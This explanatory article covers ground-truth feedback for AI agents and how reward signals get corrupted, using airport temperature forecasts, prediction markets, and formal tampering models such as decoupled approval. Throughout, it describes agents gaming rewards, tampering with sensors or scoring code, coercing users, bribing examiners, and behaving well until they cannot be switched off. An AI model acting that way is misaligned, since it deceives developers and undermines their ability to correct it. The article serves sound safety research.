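# Ground-Truth Feedback for Autonomous AI Agents and Its Resistance to Tampering

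## What a ground-truth signal is and where it can be corrupted

Ground-truth feedback is information for training or judging an AI system that comes from what happened in the world, rather than from a person's or another model's opinion of the system's work. For example, a weather forecaster who predicts rain gets ground-truth feedback when it either rains or stays dry. This feedback matters most for AI agents because they work through long tasks without anyone checking each step.

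*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, companies and government bodies, defines an agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain results along the way, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, use websites or hand work to other agents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review backed by 29 governments, developers build agents by giving a general-purpose model tools such as a memory and a web browser, along with the code that ties them together. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, counts a system as an agent only if it can do most of a task independently, changes things through its tools rather than only conversing, and can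 break a broad objective such as "make money" into smaller ones. Once an agent has attempted a task, somebody has to decide whether it did well.

### How an agent learns from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train such systems, the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model so that the kinds of action that preceded high rewards become more likely. If the rewards at successive steps are R₁, R₂, …, Rₘ, training searches for the policy (the agent's rule for choosing its next action, given what it has observed) that maximises the expected value of R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ. The task itself isn't part of that sum, so if two ways of behaving produce the same total, nothing in the algorithm favours the one the developers intended.

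The reward is one kind of feedback signal, which is any information that people use to train an agent, score it, or decide whether to accept its work. Developers can get the reward from several sources. One is a reward model, a second model that they train on people's judgments to predict how those people would rate a piece of work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes training such a model on users' feedback and using its outputs as the agent's rewards. If an agent had to repair an online shop that loses some of its customers' orders, the reward model would score the repair roughly as an engineer reading the code would.

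Once written, an automatic test can score an agent's work without human judgment. For example, a program can place a hundred dummy orders, count how many arrive and compute the reward from the count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this approach, which it calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as a method for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and coding.

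An outcome signal is based on what happens in the world after the agent acts. The developer lets the repaired shop run for a month and computes the reward from the number of real orders that went missing. A month of work may contain thousands of actions, and the final number doesn't show which ones contributed to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Leike and colleagues want the training algorithm to solve it, so that the user only has to judge results.

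The reward model may give a high score to a repair that merely reads well, and the test covers only the kinds of order its author thought of. The number of orders that go missing over a month is much closer to what the shop's owner cares about. But somebody still has to count them, and may overlook an order if the customer never complains.

### From the fact to the reward

Strictly, "ground truth" is the fact about an outcome, and a ground-truth signal is a report of that fact, though people often use "ground truth" for the signal itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer wants done, from the observed reward, whatever number reaches the agent. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) separates true feedback from the feedback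 the agent receives, and notes that hardware failure and manipulation of the supervisor can make the two differ. Formal models of tampering define this difference exactly.

The feedback chain from fact to reward has four steps: the event, its measurement, a ruling on what the measurement means, and the delivery of the reward. For example, a hypothetical agent has to forecast the next day's high temperature at an American airport as a whole number in degrees Fahrenheit. It earns 10 points if the number matches the actual high and loses a point for every degree of error. The agent forecasts 87°F.

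The event is the warming of the air over the airfield. If the air peaks at 87°F, that is the fact, and nobody can have misreported it because nobody has reported it yet. But the event can still have a cause that makes it bad feedback. A grass fire beside the runway might accidentally heat the air to 91°F, which has no bearing on the agent's skill with weather maps. Somebody who wanted a hotter day on record could also try to heat the air deliberately. That is hard to do across a whole airfield, so temperature is close to an exogenous signal, one the agent can't influence except by doing the task.

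The official high temperature at a major American airport is an average of many thermometer readings. According to the National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, the airport's automated station takes a reading about every ten seconds, averages the readings into one value a minute, and averages those values over a rolling five minutes. The day's high is the largest of these rolling averages, in whole degrees. The Iowa Environmental Mesonet, a weather data service, gives the averaging period as two minutes, so the exact window is uncertain. In the Weather Service's own example, the warmest single minute reached 82°F but the highest average was 80°F, even though every instrument was working correctly.

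Unintentional errors occur when a station malfunctions and sends wrong values or none. The agency calls this rare and relies on automatic checks, human observers and its own meteorologists to catch the bad data. Corruption at this step means somebody causes the station to record 91°F while the air over the airfield is 87°F. Even if every later step works correctly, the agent loses four points for a correct forecast.

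The ruling is necessary because one sensor can feed several reports. *Nuances in the Calculations of Daily Temperature Market Values* (Brown, 2026), a note for brokerage customers, uses illustrative data to show how one station can yield three different highs for the same afternoon. The Weather Service's daily climate report gives 87°F. The agency's live display gives 88°F because its systems convert 87°F to 30.6°C, round that to 31°C, convert it back to 87.8°F and round again. The hourly airport bulletins reach only 86°F because the peak fell between two of them.

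An accurate ruling follows the source that the developer fixed beforehand, and if that source is the climate report, the agent gets its 10 points. If a script reads the live display by mistake, the agent loses a point. The same might happen if a script ends the day at midnight. *Weather Markets*, a help page from Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events, explains that the climate reports keep to standard time all year, so in summer their day runs from 1:00 a.m. to 12:59 a.m. the next morning. Someone can also corrupt the ruling without changing the measurements, by paying or persuading the person in charge of scoring to accept 88°F as the measurement that counts.

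During delivery, the scoring program subtracts the error from 10 and writes the result into the training record next to the forecast. A programming mistake could pair Tuesday's reward with Wednesday's forecast, or reverse a sign so that larger errors receive higher rewards. Delivery is corrupted when someone, possibly the agent itself, alters the program or the stored number so that the record holds a 10 whatever the forecast was. Leike and colleagues include both the reward model's code and the machine register that holds the reward among the parts an agent might interfere with.

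### Gaming, tampering and outcome manipulation

Reward gaming means scoring well through a flaw in what the developer chose to measure, while the measuring process stays intact. Suppose the developer of the temperature agent forgot to set a deadline. The agent could submit its forecast at eleven at night, hours after the temperature peaked, and collect 10 points nearly every time. The station would still record the right temperature, the ruling would still follow the right report, and the agent would still receive the right number. The fault is in the scoring rule, not in any of the four steps in the chain that carry it out.

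Deciding what counts as a flaw takes judgment. Leike and colleagues stress that a loophole can be hard to tell from the kind of surprising solution developers hope for. Their example of a welcome surprise is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game.

Tampering means changing the measurement, the ruling or the delivery so that the signal no longer matches the fact. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, which turns information about the world into a number, from tampering with the information that goes into it. Altering a scoring program is an example of the first, and falsifying a station reading is an example of the second. When a person makes the ruling, that person is also part of the chain. Kumar and colleagues imagine an automated personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games.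 The user's wishes then become easier to predict and satisfy, so the assistant's ratings go up.

Many discussions call both gaming and tampering "reward hacking", but the two may need different repairs. Leike and colleagues argue that a more accurate reward model would in principle cure gaming, whereas tampering may call for stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback. A better reward model doesn't stop someone other than the developer from editing the training record.

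Outcome manipulation happens at the event. A person or agent changes what the signal measures in order to gain from the result. Airport temperature offers little scope for this. But if an agent is forecasting how many flights will leave late tomorrow and has access to the departure schedule, it can easily make a forecast of forty delays come true. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the human example of a congressional staffer who may know better than the public how a key vote will go and can also influence it. Better sensors and safer records don't prevent this kind of manipulation, because the signal is accurate about what happened.

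Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people chose it for once they reward high values of it. Leike and colleagues list BLEU, a standard automatic score for the accuracy of machine translation, among the poor proxies that produce degenerate solutions when a system optimises them directly. The agent needs no plan or motive for this to happen, because training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, even if the score was false.

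### Prediction market contracts as ready-made labels

The temperature agent's developer had to build the whole scoring system. Prediction markets, which trade contracts on whether a stated event will happen, seem to provide one ready-made. A contract usually costs between 1 and 99 cents and pays $1 if it proves correct and nothing otherwise, according to the American Institute for Boys and Men (2026), which wants lawmakers to curb these markets. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a guide by the law firm Dechert, gives a hypothetical contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall on New York City on March 15, 2026. A buyer pays $0.75 for "yes". If 10 inches fall, the contract pays $1 and the buyer gains 25 cents. If only 6 inches fall, the buyer loses the 75 cents.

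If the chance of that much snow is p, the buyer's expected profit before fees is p × $1 − $0.75, which is positive only when p is above 75%. Traders therefore read the price as a probability. *Start trading Prediction Markets*, a customer introduction from the exchange operator CME Group, equates a price of $0.05 with a chance of about 5%.

The price is still an opinion, however much money is behind it. A developer who wants ground truth needs the settlement, which is the final ruling on the outcome and the payment that follows. In machine learning, the correct answer to a training example is called a label. Good labels take work to produce, but a settled contract already comes with one. Somebody worded the question in advance, set a date, named the resolution source (the sensor, publication or price that decides the outcome) and later announced a yes or a no, all for reasons unrelated to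 any AI agent. The developer can ask the agent on March 14 for the chance of heavy snow and score the answer once the contract has settled.

The same four steps lie behind that yes or no, and the wording of the contract matters a good deal. *CHIHIGH*, Kalshi's rules for contracts on the daily high temperature at Chicago's Midway airport, bases payment on the maximum temperature in the National Weather Service's daily climate report and excludes any revision made after the contract expires. Kalshi's *LAHIGH* does the same for Los Angeles. But the Weather Service treats these figures as preliminary until a quality check three months or more later. A contract can therefore settle exactly as its rules require on a figure that the government later corrects. The settlement remains final for the trader, but it gives a developer who wanted to teach an agent about the weather a wrong label.

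As a precaution, Kalshi may delay a ruling when the high temperature in the climate report disagrees with the six-hour or 24-hour highs in the airport bulletins, or is lower than an earlier preliminary figure. But its hourly temperature contracts use data from a private firm, The Weather Company, whose figure is final even if the Weather Service publishes a different one. Other markets leave the ruling to an operator or a vote.

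An agent can corrupt such a label if it can reach any step of the chain. An accident, such as a failed sensor, can also corrupt it. A market gives traders a financial motive to corrupt the label, even if they have no interest in the agent. For example, a trader who paid 20 cents each for 10,000 contracts on a high of 88°F or more loses $2,000 if the report correctly gives 87°F, but gains $8,000 if it wrongly gives 88°F. The wrong report would also penalize an agent that forecast 87°F, and training would nudge it towards warmer forecasts.

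## Arguments for and against judging agents by outcomes

An outcome signal is open to tampering at any step between the outcome itself and the reward. People who still want to train agents on outcomes argue that the alternatives are worse. A developer who doesn't wait for the outcome has to rely on an opinion of the work from a person, another model or the agent itself.

### The trouble with opinions

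A person who rates long work soon runs out of time to check it. If an agent spends a week rewriting an online shop's software, an engineer who has one afternoon to review it can read only part of it. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing it, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

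Raters may be impressed by work they can't check. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of reinforcement-learning agents, considers a setup in which human auditors score an AI's proposals. He expects the AI's explanations to grow more elaborate with training, then gradually become manipulative, and to include outright disinformation wherever the auditors can't check a claim. This prediction isn't based on an experiment, but it doesn't require the AI to be malicious. A reward model probably has the same weakness as the auditors, since it learned from people's ratings.

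An agent that grades its own work is likely to repeat its mistakes when grading. Suppose it wrongly believes that a shop sells only to American addresses. It writes code that drops Canadian orders, tests the code only on American orders and passes itself. *Generalising from Self-Produced Data* (Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious but weaker argument for an outside check. It cites the logician Alfred Tarski, who argued that nobody can correctly define truth for a language using only that language, and infers that a language model can find "1 + 1 = 328" improbable but can never establish that it is false. But Tarski was writing about definitions of truth for whole languages, and even a calculator can show that this sum is wrong.

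### Rewards from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) make the best-known case for judging agents by outcomes. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert scores an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards, which arise from the agent's environment. A health assistant's reward might combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a materials-design agent's reward might be the simulated strength of the material.

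People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty is describing a consequence, whereas an expert who reads the recipe and approves it is guessing at one. Silver and Sutton object to human judgment only when the judge hasn't seen the result.

Their argument depends on the premise that experts often can't recognise a better strategy in advance. They support it with a thought experiment: an agent that learned only from the thoughts of people 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and only contact with the world could correct it. They also give a real example, AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by humans and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system.

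AlphaProof shows that an agent can go far beyond its human examples when it has an exact check. But a proving system is a program that accepts or rejects a proof, so it is much more like an automatic test than a heart-rate monitor. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning mastered closed problems with precise rewards but not open-ended ones. They think agents that can operate computers and act in the world will now master open-ended problems too. They may be right, but the proofs and board games they cite can't establish it.

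### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

The ceiling is also lower for some tasks than for others, because people can often recognise a solution that they couldn't have found. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification, and proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He lists five conditions: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons meets all five. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

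Real outcomes often do badly on this list. Everyone can agree on the number of orders a shop loses in a month, but that number takes a month to arrive, and a Christmas rush could hide the effect of the repair. Karpathy, another AI researcher, makes a similar argument about verifiable tasks. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he adds that the agent must be able to start again from the same position, which is impossible for a shop that has already traded through December. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test.

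A developer can sometimes do the slow part of checking an answer beforehand. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and Wei recommends such preparation. A settled prediction market contract can also serve as an answer key, which is one reason researchers have used forecasting as a training task.

The argument depends on the check tracking quality, which may be its weak point. Wei thinks any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram is working properly, but an online shop that silently loses one order in fifty would pass that inspection. The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that close study of a household product, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, usually reveals flaws that the buyer didn't know to look for and the manufacturer therefore had little reason to fix. Training makes this problem worse because it selects attempts that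 pass the check, including unusual ones that the check may wrongly accept even if it works on ordinary attempts.

### An open-ended number

Alhajir and colleagues propose an extreme form of grounded reward. A model's reward would be based on one number with no upper limit, such as an account's followers, the value of a trading portfolio or the disk space the model occupies. In their main design, the model writes code to gain disk space, an automatic checker measures how much each attempt gained, and the successful attempts become training data for the next round. No person judges whether a strategy was good. They describe an implementation and some early testing, but give no measurements of whether the model improves.

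Whether outcomes are a good way to judge an agent depends on the number used to measure them. In their paper's summary, Alhajir and colleagues call for a number that the system can influence but "not trivially manipulate", while in the main text they call for one that it can "not control or game". The second standard is much stricter, and their examples don't meet it. They count any method as legitimate unless it edits the metric itself. Under this rule, an agent can succeed by buying followers, which may not give its owner the audience he wanted. It can also succeed by hacking the owner's other trading accounts, in which case the profits may be his own money.

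They could fairly answer that they want general capability rather than any particular service, and that an agent that can do these things is more capable than one that can't. In their words, "a richer model is smarter than a poorer one." That may be true, but then the number measures an agent's ability to increase that number, and an owner with a particular task needs to measure something else. They concede that the disk-space version would be too ungovernable to sell.

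A hypothetical calculation shows how much "not trivially" requires. Suppose an agent spends $2 of computing time to attract each real follower. It can also add fake ones for 50 cents each after spending $3,000 once to get past the platform's defences. For n followers, the honest route costs 2n dollars and the fake route costs 3,000 + 0.5n, so faking is cheaper once n passes 2,000. If the reward stopped growing at 1,000 followers, honest work would stay cheaper, at $2,000 against $3,500. Alhajir and colleagues want a number with no upper limit so that the agent always has more to gain, but this also means that any one-time barrier eventually becomes worth breaking. Honest work stays cheaper at every scale only if each extra fake follower costs at least as much as a real one, even for agents far more skilled than the one the developer tested.

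### Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton

Silver and Sutton don't want a single fixed number for a general-purpose assistant, because users couldn't steer it. They suggest a reward function that adapts to the user's goal. A neural network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, and puts out the reward. In a simple version, if the environment supplies signals x₁, …, xₖ, the reward is

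R = w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ.

The weights w would be higher for heart rate, sleep and steps if the user wants to get fitter, and for exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. The agent learns to maximise R, while a second, outer process adjusts the weights to maximise the user's reported satisfaction. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. They hope that a little human feedback can guide a lot of independent learning, and that if an agent making paperclips worried people, their signs of concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They don't promise a perfect result, and they accept that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

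Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that agents judged by outcomes could become extremely capable, but argues that no one knows how to align their goals with those of their users. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could force the user to exercise. This is outcome manipulation, because the tracker would accurately record real steps. The agent could instead attach the tracker to a paint shaker, which is tampering with the measurement. An agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner, which would corrupt the examiner's ruling.

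Byrnes thinks adjusting the weights doesn't help. With 100 signals to combine, the outer process searches a 100-dimensional space of reward functions, and he thinks every one of them is dangerous for a sufficiently capable agent to maximise. User satisfaction is no safer, since the agent could coerce the user into reporting it. The argument depends on the claim that every function in the space is dangerous. Byrnes supports this claim with examples and offers to explain how an agent could game any reward function that someone writes down. That is a good reason for suspicion but not a proof, and Byrnes himself believes that a safe reward function probably exists somewhere.

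The natural reply is that developers can correct mistakes as they appear. In what Byrnes calls the usual debugging loop, developers train the agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. He grants that this works now and will for a while, but argues that it will stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by behaving well until nobody can switch it off. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether developers can find and fix the fault before an agent is able to hide it. Commenters on Byrnes's essay took both sides. One leaned towards thinking that developers would have to solve reward gaming anyway to reach extreme capabilities. Another expected the fixes to hold in every case that developers test, but to fail in more extreme ones.

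Byrnes's argument is about future agents that get nearly all of their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He thinks the language models of 2025 were safer because they inherited most of their habits from human writing, so his argument applies to an agent only as far as reinforcement learning has replaced those habits. He also worries that an agent may learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward during training. This is a serious problem, but it can arise with a human rater's scores just as well as with a heart-rate monitor, so it isn't an objection to judging by outcomes in particular.

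Byrnes considers a shorter-term reward, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. An agent with this reward has little to gain from a scheme that takes years, but it also has no reason to make good long-term plans, which were a large part of what Silver and Sutton wanted from it.

### Supervising the process

Ought, a research organisation, had already proposed a way to avoid the incentive. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* distinguishes systems that developers optimise as a whole for final results from systems that divide a task into steps people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning at each step. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, without needing to watch a series of similar telescopes fail. An AI that advises a business could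 learn from the profits that followed past decisions. Under process supervision, it would instead learn to make decisions that look sound in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help examine them. Ought is deliberately recommending what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement.

One of Ought's reasons against judging agents by outcomes is that some outcomes arrive too late to guide a decision. A person who wants to know a vaccine's effects over several decades can't wait for the outcome, and neither can a government choosing a policy on AI. The other reason is that systems can game measured outcomes, which don't fully separate things that are good from things that seem good. Ought expects that sufficiently capable systems will eventually corrupt sensors or institutions if that is the easier way to get a high score.

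Both reasons depend on being able to break a long task into short ones that make sense separately. Ought sketches how the question of whether to take iron supplements might be divided: make the question precise, search for studies, discard those with the wrong population or a high risk of bias, and combine the rest. A supervisor can check each of those steps. It is much less clear how to divide up the moment when a scientist has a new idea, and Silver and Sutton's ceiling applies again here, because a supervisor can reject a step only for reasons he understands.

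Some evidence from mathematics favours judging individual steps over judging outcomes. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a reward model trained on judgments of individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on final results. OpenAI said it didn't know how broadly this would apply outside mathematics. The result may not generalise, because each line of a mathematical solution is supposed to follow from earlier ones, and few other kinds of work are so easy to check line by line.

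Ought acknowledges that a company that supervises the process may fall behind one that doesn't. Developers can almost always improve at least one measure of performance by training the whole system for it, and in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole outperformed those built from separate, structured parts.

Byrnes expects agents trained without feedback from outcomes to be much less capable. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* he examines a related proposal by Holden Karnofsky, in which an auditor scores a proposed step before anyone carries it out, and nothing that happens afterwards affects the training. Researchers have since tested a version called MONA. Byrnes compares the resulting agent to an employee who believes, each time he sends an email, that the world is about to end and that his boss will judge him on that email alone. The employee doesn't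 care whether anyone replies, so he may write excellent emails and still be very bad at running a project.

Byrnes still thinks the proposal removes one danger. If the consequences of real actions never reach the training algorithm, training can't reward an agent for gaining money or influence in the world. It can reward the agent for fooling the auditor, but Byrnes considers that much less bad than manipulating people into helping it escape. He thinks neither kind of supervision solves the problem that the agent may have hidden goals.

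### Withholding the consequences

A more radical design makes the training signal entirely independent of consequences. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a system that the organisation LawZero is building to predict events without preferring any of them. Its central part, the estimator, gives the probability that a statement is true. Another part, the generator, proposes hypotheses and arguments for the estimator to assess.

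The design relies on a property called consequence invariance. The trained estimator and every update made during training must be the same under any utility function, meaning any way of ranking the effects that a prediction might have on the world. This rules out standard reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends on the effects of the model's output.

Fornasiere and colleagues withhold only feedback about what happened because of the estimator's own answers, which leaves room for other ground truth. The estimator still learns to make accurate predictions from the data at hand, and they take unusual care over the facts in those data. For example, they would change the sentence "the Sun revolves around the Earth" into the true record that Ptolemy wrote it.

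Training on real outcomes can reward a forecasting system for causing harm. Suppose a famous system announces the chance that a bank will fail this week. If it announces 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it announces 98%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 98%. Both forecasts are accurate. Suppose also that the developer penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0. When the forecast equals the true chance p, the average penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0196 for the 98% forecast. Training would therefore favour the forecast that ruins the bank, because the bank's fate is easier to predict when depositors panic.

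Fornasiere and colleagues call this problem performative prediction. They propose asking only hypothetical questions during training, of the form "what would be the probability of this event if you answered q?" for different values of q. If several answers would each come true, a rule that ignores their consequences chooses among them, for example by picking the least committal one about the future. They say that getting accurate answers to the hypothetical questions remains an open problem. This is a large gap, because the method needs those answers to identify the options it chooses from.

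The Scientist AI design also assumes that a system can become highly intelligent without acquiring goals. Its designers argue that the estimator starts as a random network, which has no goals, and that training gives it no reason to acquire any. Silver and Sutton would doubt that such a system could become highly intelligent, because they think that progress beyond existing ideas requires experiments, and the Scientist AI runs none of its own. When two theories fit past data equally well, it averages their predictions instead of testing which is right.

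Fornasiere and colleagues can reply that people will run the experiments, and that the system is useful as a guardrail that estimates whether another agent's proposed action would cause harm. But the estimator would then be judging actions before anyone has seen their results. They accept that its generator may produce misleading arguments, because they expect the estimator to assess those arguments neutrally. LawZero is still building and testing the components, so it is not yet known whether a capable persuader could fool the estimator.

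### When an outcome is worth the incentive

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Wei says people can optimise virtually anything they can measure, which is why Ought is alarmed. Silver and Sutton admit that rewards can go wrong, and Byrnes admits that agents which never learn from consequences will probably be worse at long projects. The narrower question that remains is for which tasks the benefits of judging agents by outcomes outweigh the risks of the incentive this creates.

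A forecast of tomorrow's temperature at an airport is easy to judge by its outcome. The developer can check it within a day, the agent has almost no way to change the temperature, and an expert's opinion of the forecast would add little. If the agent predicts a vaccine's effects over thirty years, the developer has no outcome to use and must judge the agent's reasoning.

The online shop is a harder case. A count of missing orders would catch faults that an engineer overlooks, but an agent with access to the order records could lower the count by deleting the evidence or turning away customers with complicated orders. A developer might keep the records out of the agent's reach and have an engineer approve each change. Ought describes a similar compromise for business advice, in which the system imitates decisions that people judged sound in advance and uses predicted long-term results only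 to choose between options that look about equally good.

Silver and Sutton's health assistant may be the hardest case. The user cares about the outcome, and no doctor can review every conversation. But the assistant talks to the user every day, and a lower resting heart rate doesn't show whether it encouraged the user to exercise or frightened him into it. The developer has to judge how easily the assistant could improve the measurements without improving the user's health, which will change as the assistant becomes more capable.

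## Formal models of tampering and the criteria they yield

Since 2017, researchers have built several mathematical models of how an agent might improve a signal without improving what the signal measures. These models are much simpler than any real agent's situation, but each shows which assumptions keep a signal accurate, and a developer can check whether those assumptions hold.

### When any reading might be false

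Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, start from the usual model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, the agent's action sets the chances of each next state, and every state carries a reward. To this they add the possibility of error. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C that turns it into the number the agent receives, the observed reward:

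R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In an uncorrupted state, C leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads 1 whatever the true reward is. C can also describe the behavior of a real program for a boat-racing game, which circled a lagoon hitting the same targets while losing every race. The model treats gaming and tampering alike because C represents only the difference between the true and observed rewards, not how it arose.

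Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew from the start which readings were false. They first show that no agent can reliably do well if any true rewards and any corruption are possible.

Suppose the robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes. The robot could get these readings in either of two worlds. In the first, the kitchen reading is correct and the shower is worth 0. In the second, every true reward is 1 minus its value in the first, so the shower is worth 1, the kitchen is worth 0.2, and the kitchen reading is wrong. If the robot spends a share f of its time baking and the rest in the shower, it earns 0.8f per step in the first world and 0.2f + (1 − f) in the second, which always add up to 1. Always baking gives a regret of 0 in the first world and 0.8 in the second,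 and always showering gives the reverse. The robot minimizes its worst-case regret by splitting its time evenly, which gives a regret of 0.4 in either world. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in general, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

A developer therefore has to know more about the corruption than that it is rare. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds in which at most two states are corrupt, most states are good, and the agent can move freely between states. An agent that maximises observed reward still settles permanently in a state worth almost nothing. So does an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true reward, because it cannot find out which observations are false. With 100 states at risk of corruption, the long-run loss can reach 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

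The robot learns the shower's value only while it is in the shower, so nothing contradicts the false reading. It would do better if it could learn about the shower while outside it. A person could carefully evaluate a situation the robot isn't in, or the robot could watch which rooms an expert chooses to enter. Everitt and colleagues call this approach decoupled reinforcement learning.

Suppose two rooms, A and B, each have a true value of 0 or 1, and at most one of them garbles the information a robot receives there. If the robot can learn about a room only while in it, it might read 0 for A and 1 for B. Either reading could be false, so the robot can rule out only that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, which would require both to be false. Now suppose the robot can learn about both rooms from either one, and each time it receives the same report that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The report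 could be wrong only if both rooms were garbling information, so it must be right.

If at most q places corrupt information, the robot can establish a state's true reward by observing it from one place known to be sound, or from more than 2q places (three if one may be corrupt, five if two may be), since the majority must then be correct. The proof assumes that the corruption depends on where the robot is and not on which state it is learning about. This is plausible for a faulty sensor, but much less so for a supervisor with a mistaken opinion of showers, who will give the same wrong answer wherever the robot is.

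If no second view is available, the agent can choose at random among the states whose reading is above some threshold. If 100 states pass the threshold and two of them are corrupt, it ends up in a corrupt state 2% of the time, whereas an agent that maximises the reading chooses a corrupt state with a reading of 1. The drawback is that the agent no longer seeks out the best uncorrupted state. Everitt and colleagues find that random choice helps only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

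### Judging plans by the present reward function

In a later analysis of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues examine which agents have an incentive to cause the corruption themselves. They draw causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because the incentive may be absent even when such a path exists.

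In the paper's main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The user wants diamonds. The reward function has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds, each either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip a setting by stepping on its square. The settings initially reward rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the settings. An ordinary agent sets both to +1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area, because its actions can affect its reward through the settings.

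The remedy, which they trace to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to judge every plan by the reward function it has at the time of planning. Sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and Θₜ is the settings at that time. An ordinary agent planning at time k maximises the sum of the future rewards R(Sₜ; Θₜ). The altered agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which holds the settings at their time-k values, so changing a setting later no longer raises a plan's score.

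Such an agent can be built in two ways. In the first, the agent takes into account that its later actions will depend on whatever settings it has then. This gives it a reason to keep its present settings, so it walks around the user and gathers rocks. It no longer tampers for its own benefit, but it protects the developer's mistake. In the second, the agent plans as though its present settings will govern all its later actions, so it has no reason to change or preserve them. It steps on the user's square because that is on its way, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. This agent may waste effort, for instance by pushing rocks into the goal area and later removing them, and it won't protect its reward function from accidents. But a developer who expects to make mistakes would probably prefer the second design.

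Even this result assumes that the settings do not affect the world in any other way. If other agents can read the settings, for example, an agent may have an incentive to change them to convince the others that it will cooperate.

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed but unknown goal. Such an agent has an incentive to get accurate evidence, which is usually good, though it might go as far as interrogating the user. The designer also has to specify how the user's behaviour reveals the user's wishes, and if that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

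None of this stops an agent from falsifying the reward function's input. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Judging plans by the present reward function doesn't help, because it rewards the pictures too. Everitt and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, since an agent that taped up a picture has the information to tell it from a diamond. The reward function would then have to interpret those beliefs correctly, and the agent would need observations that sometimes reveal where the diamonds really are.

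For outcome signals, the remedy protects the scoring program better than it protects the measurement. A developer can run a scoring program on an imagined future but can't use a weather station to measure the temperature of imagined air, so someone has to predict what the station would report. If the plan includes heating the thermometer, an accurate prediction is a high reading.

### Rating one action while taking another

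*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea of learning from elsewhere to single actions. A supervisor rates an action by how good its long-term consequences are likely to be, and the agent tries only to earn a high rating for its next action. At each step, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one and submits the other for rating, and training uses the rating only to adjust how often the agent chooses the rated action.

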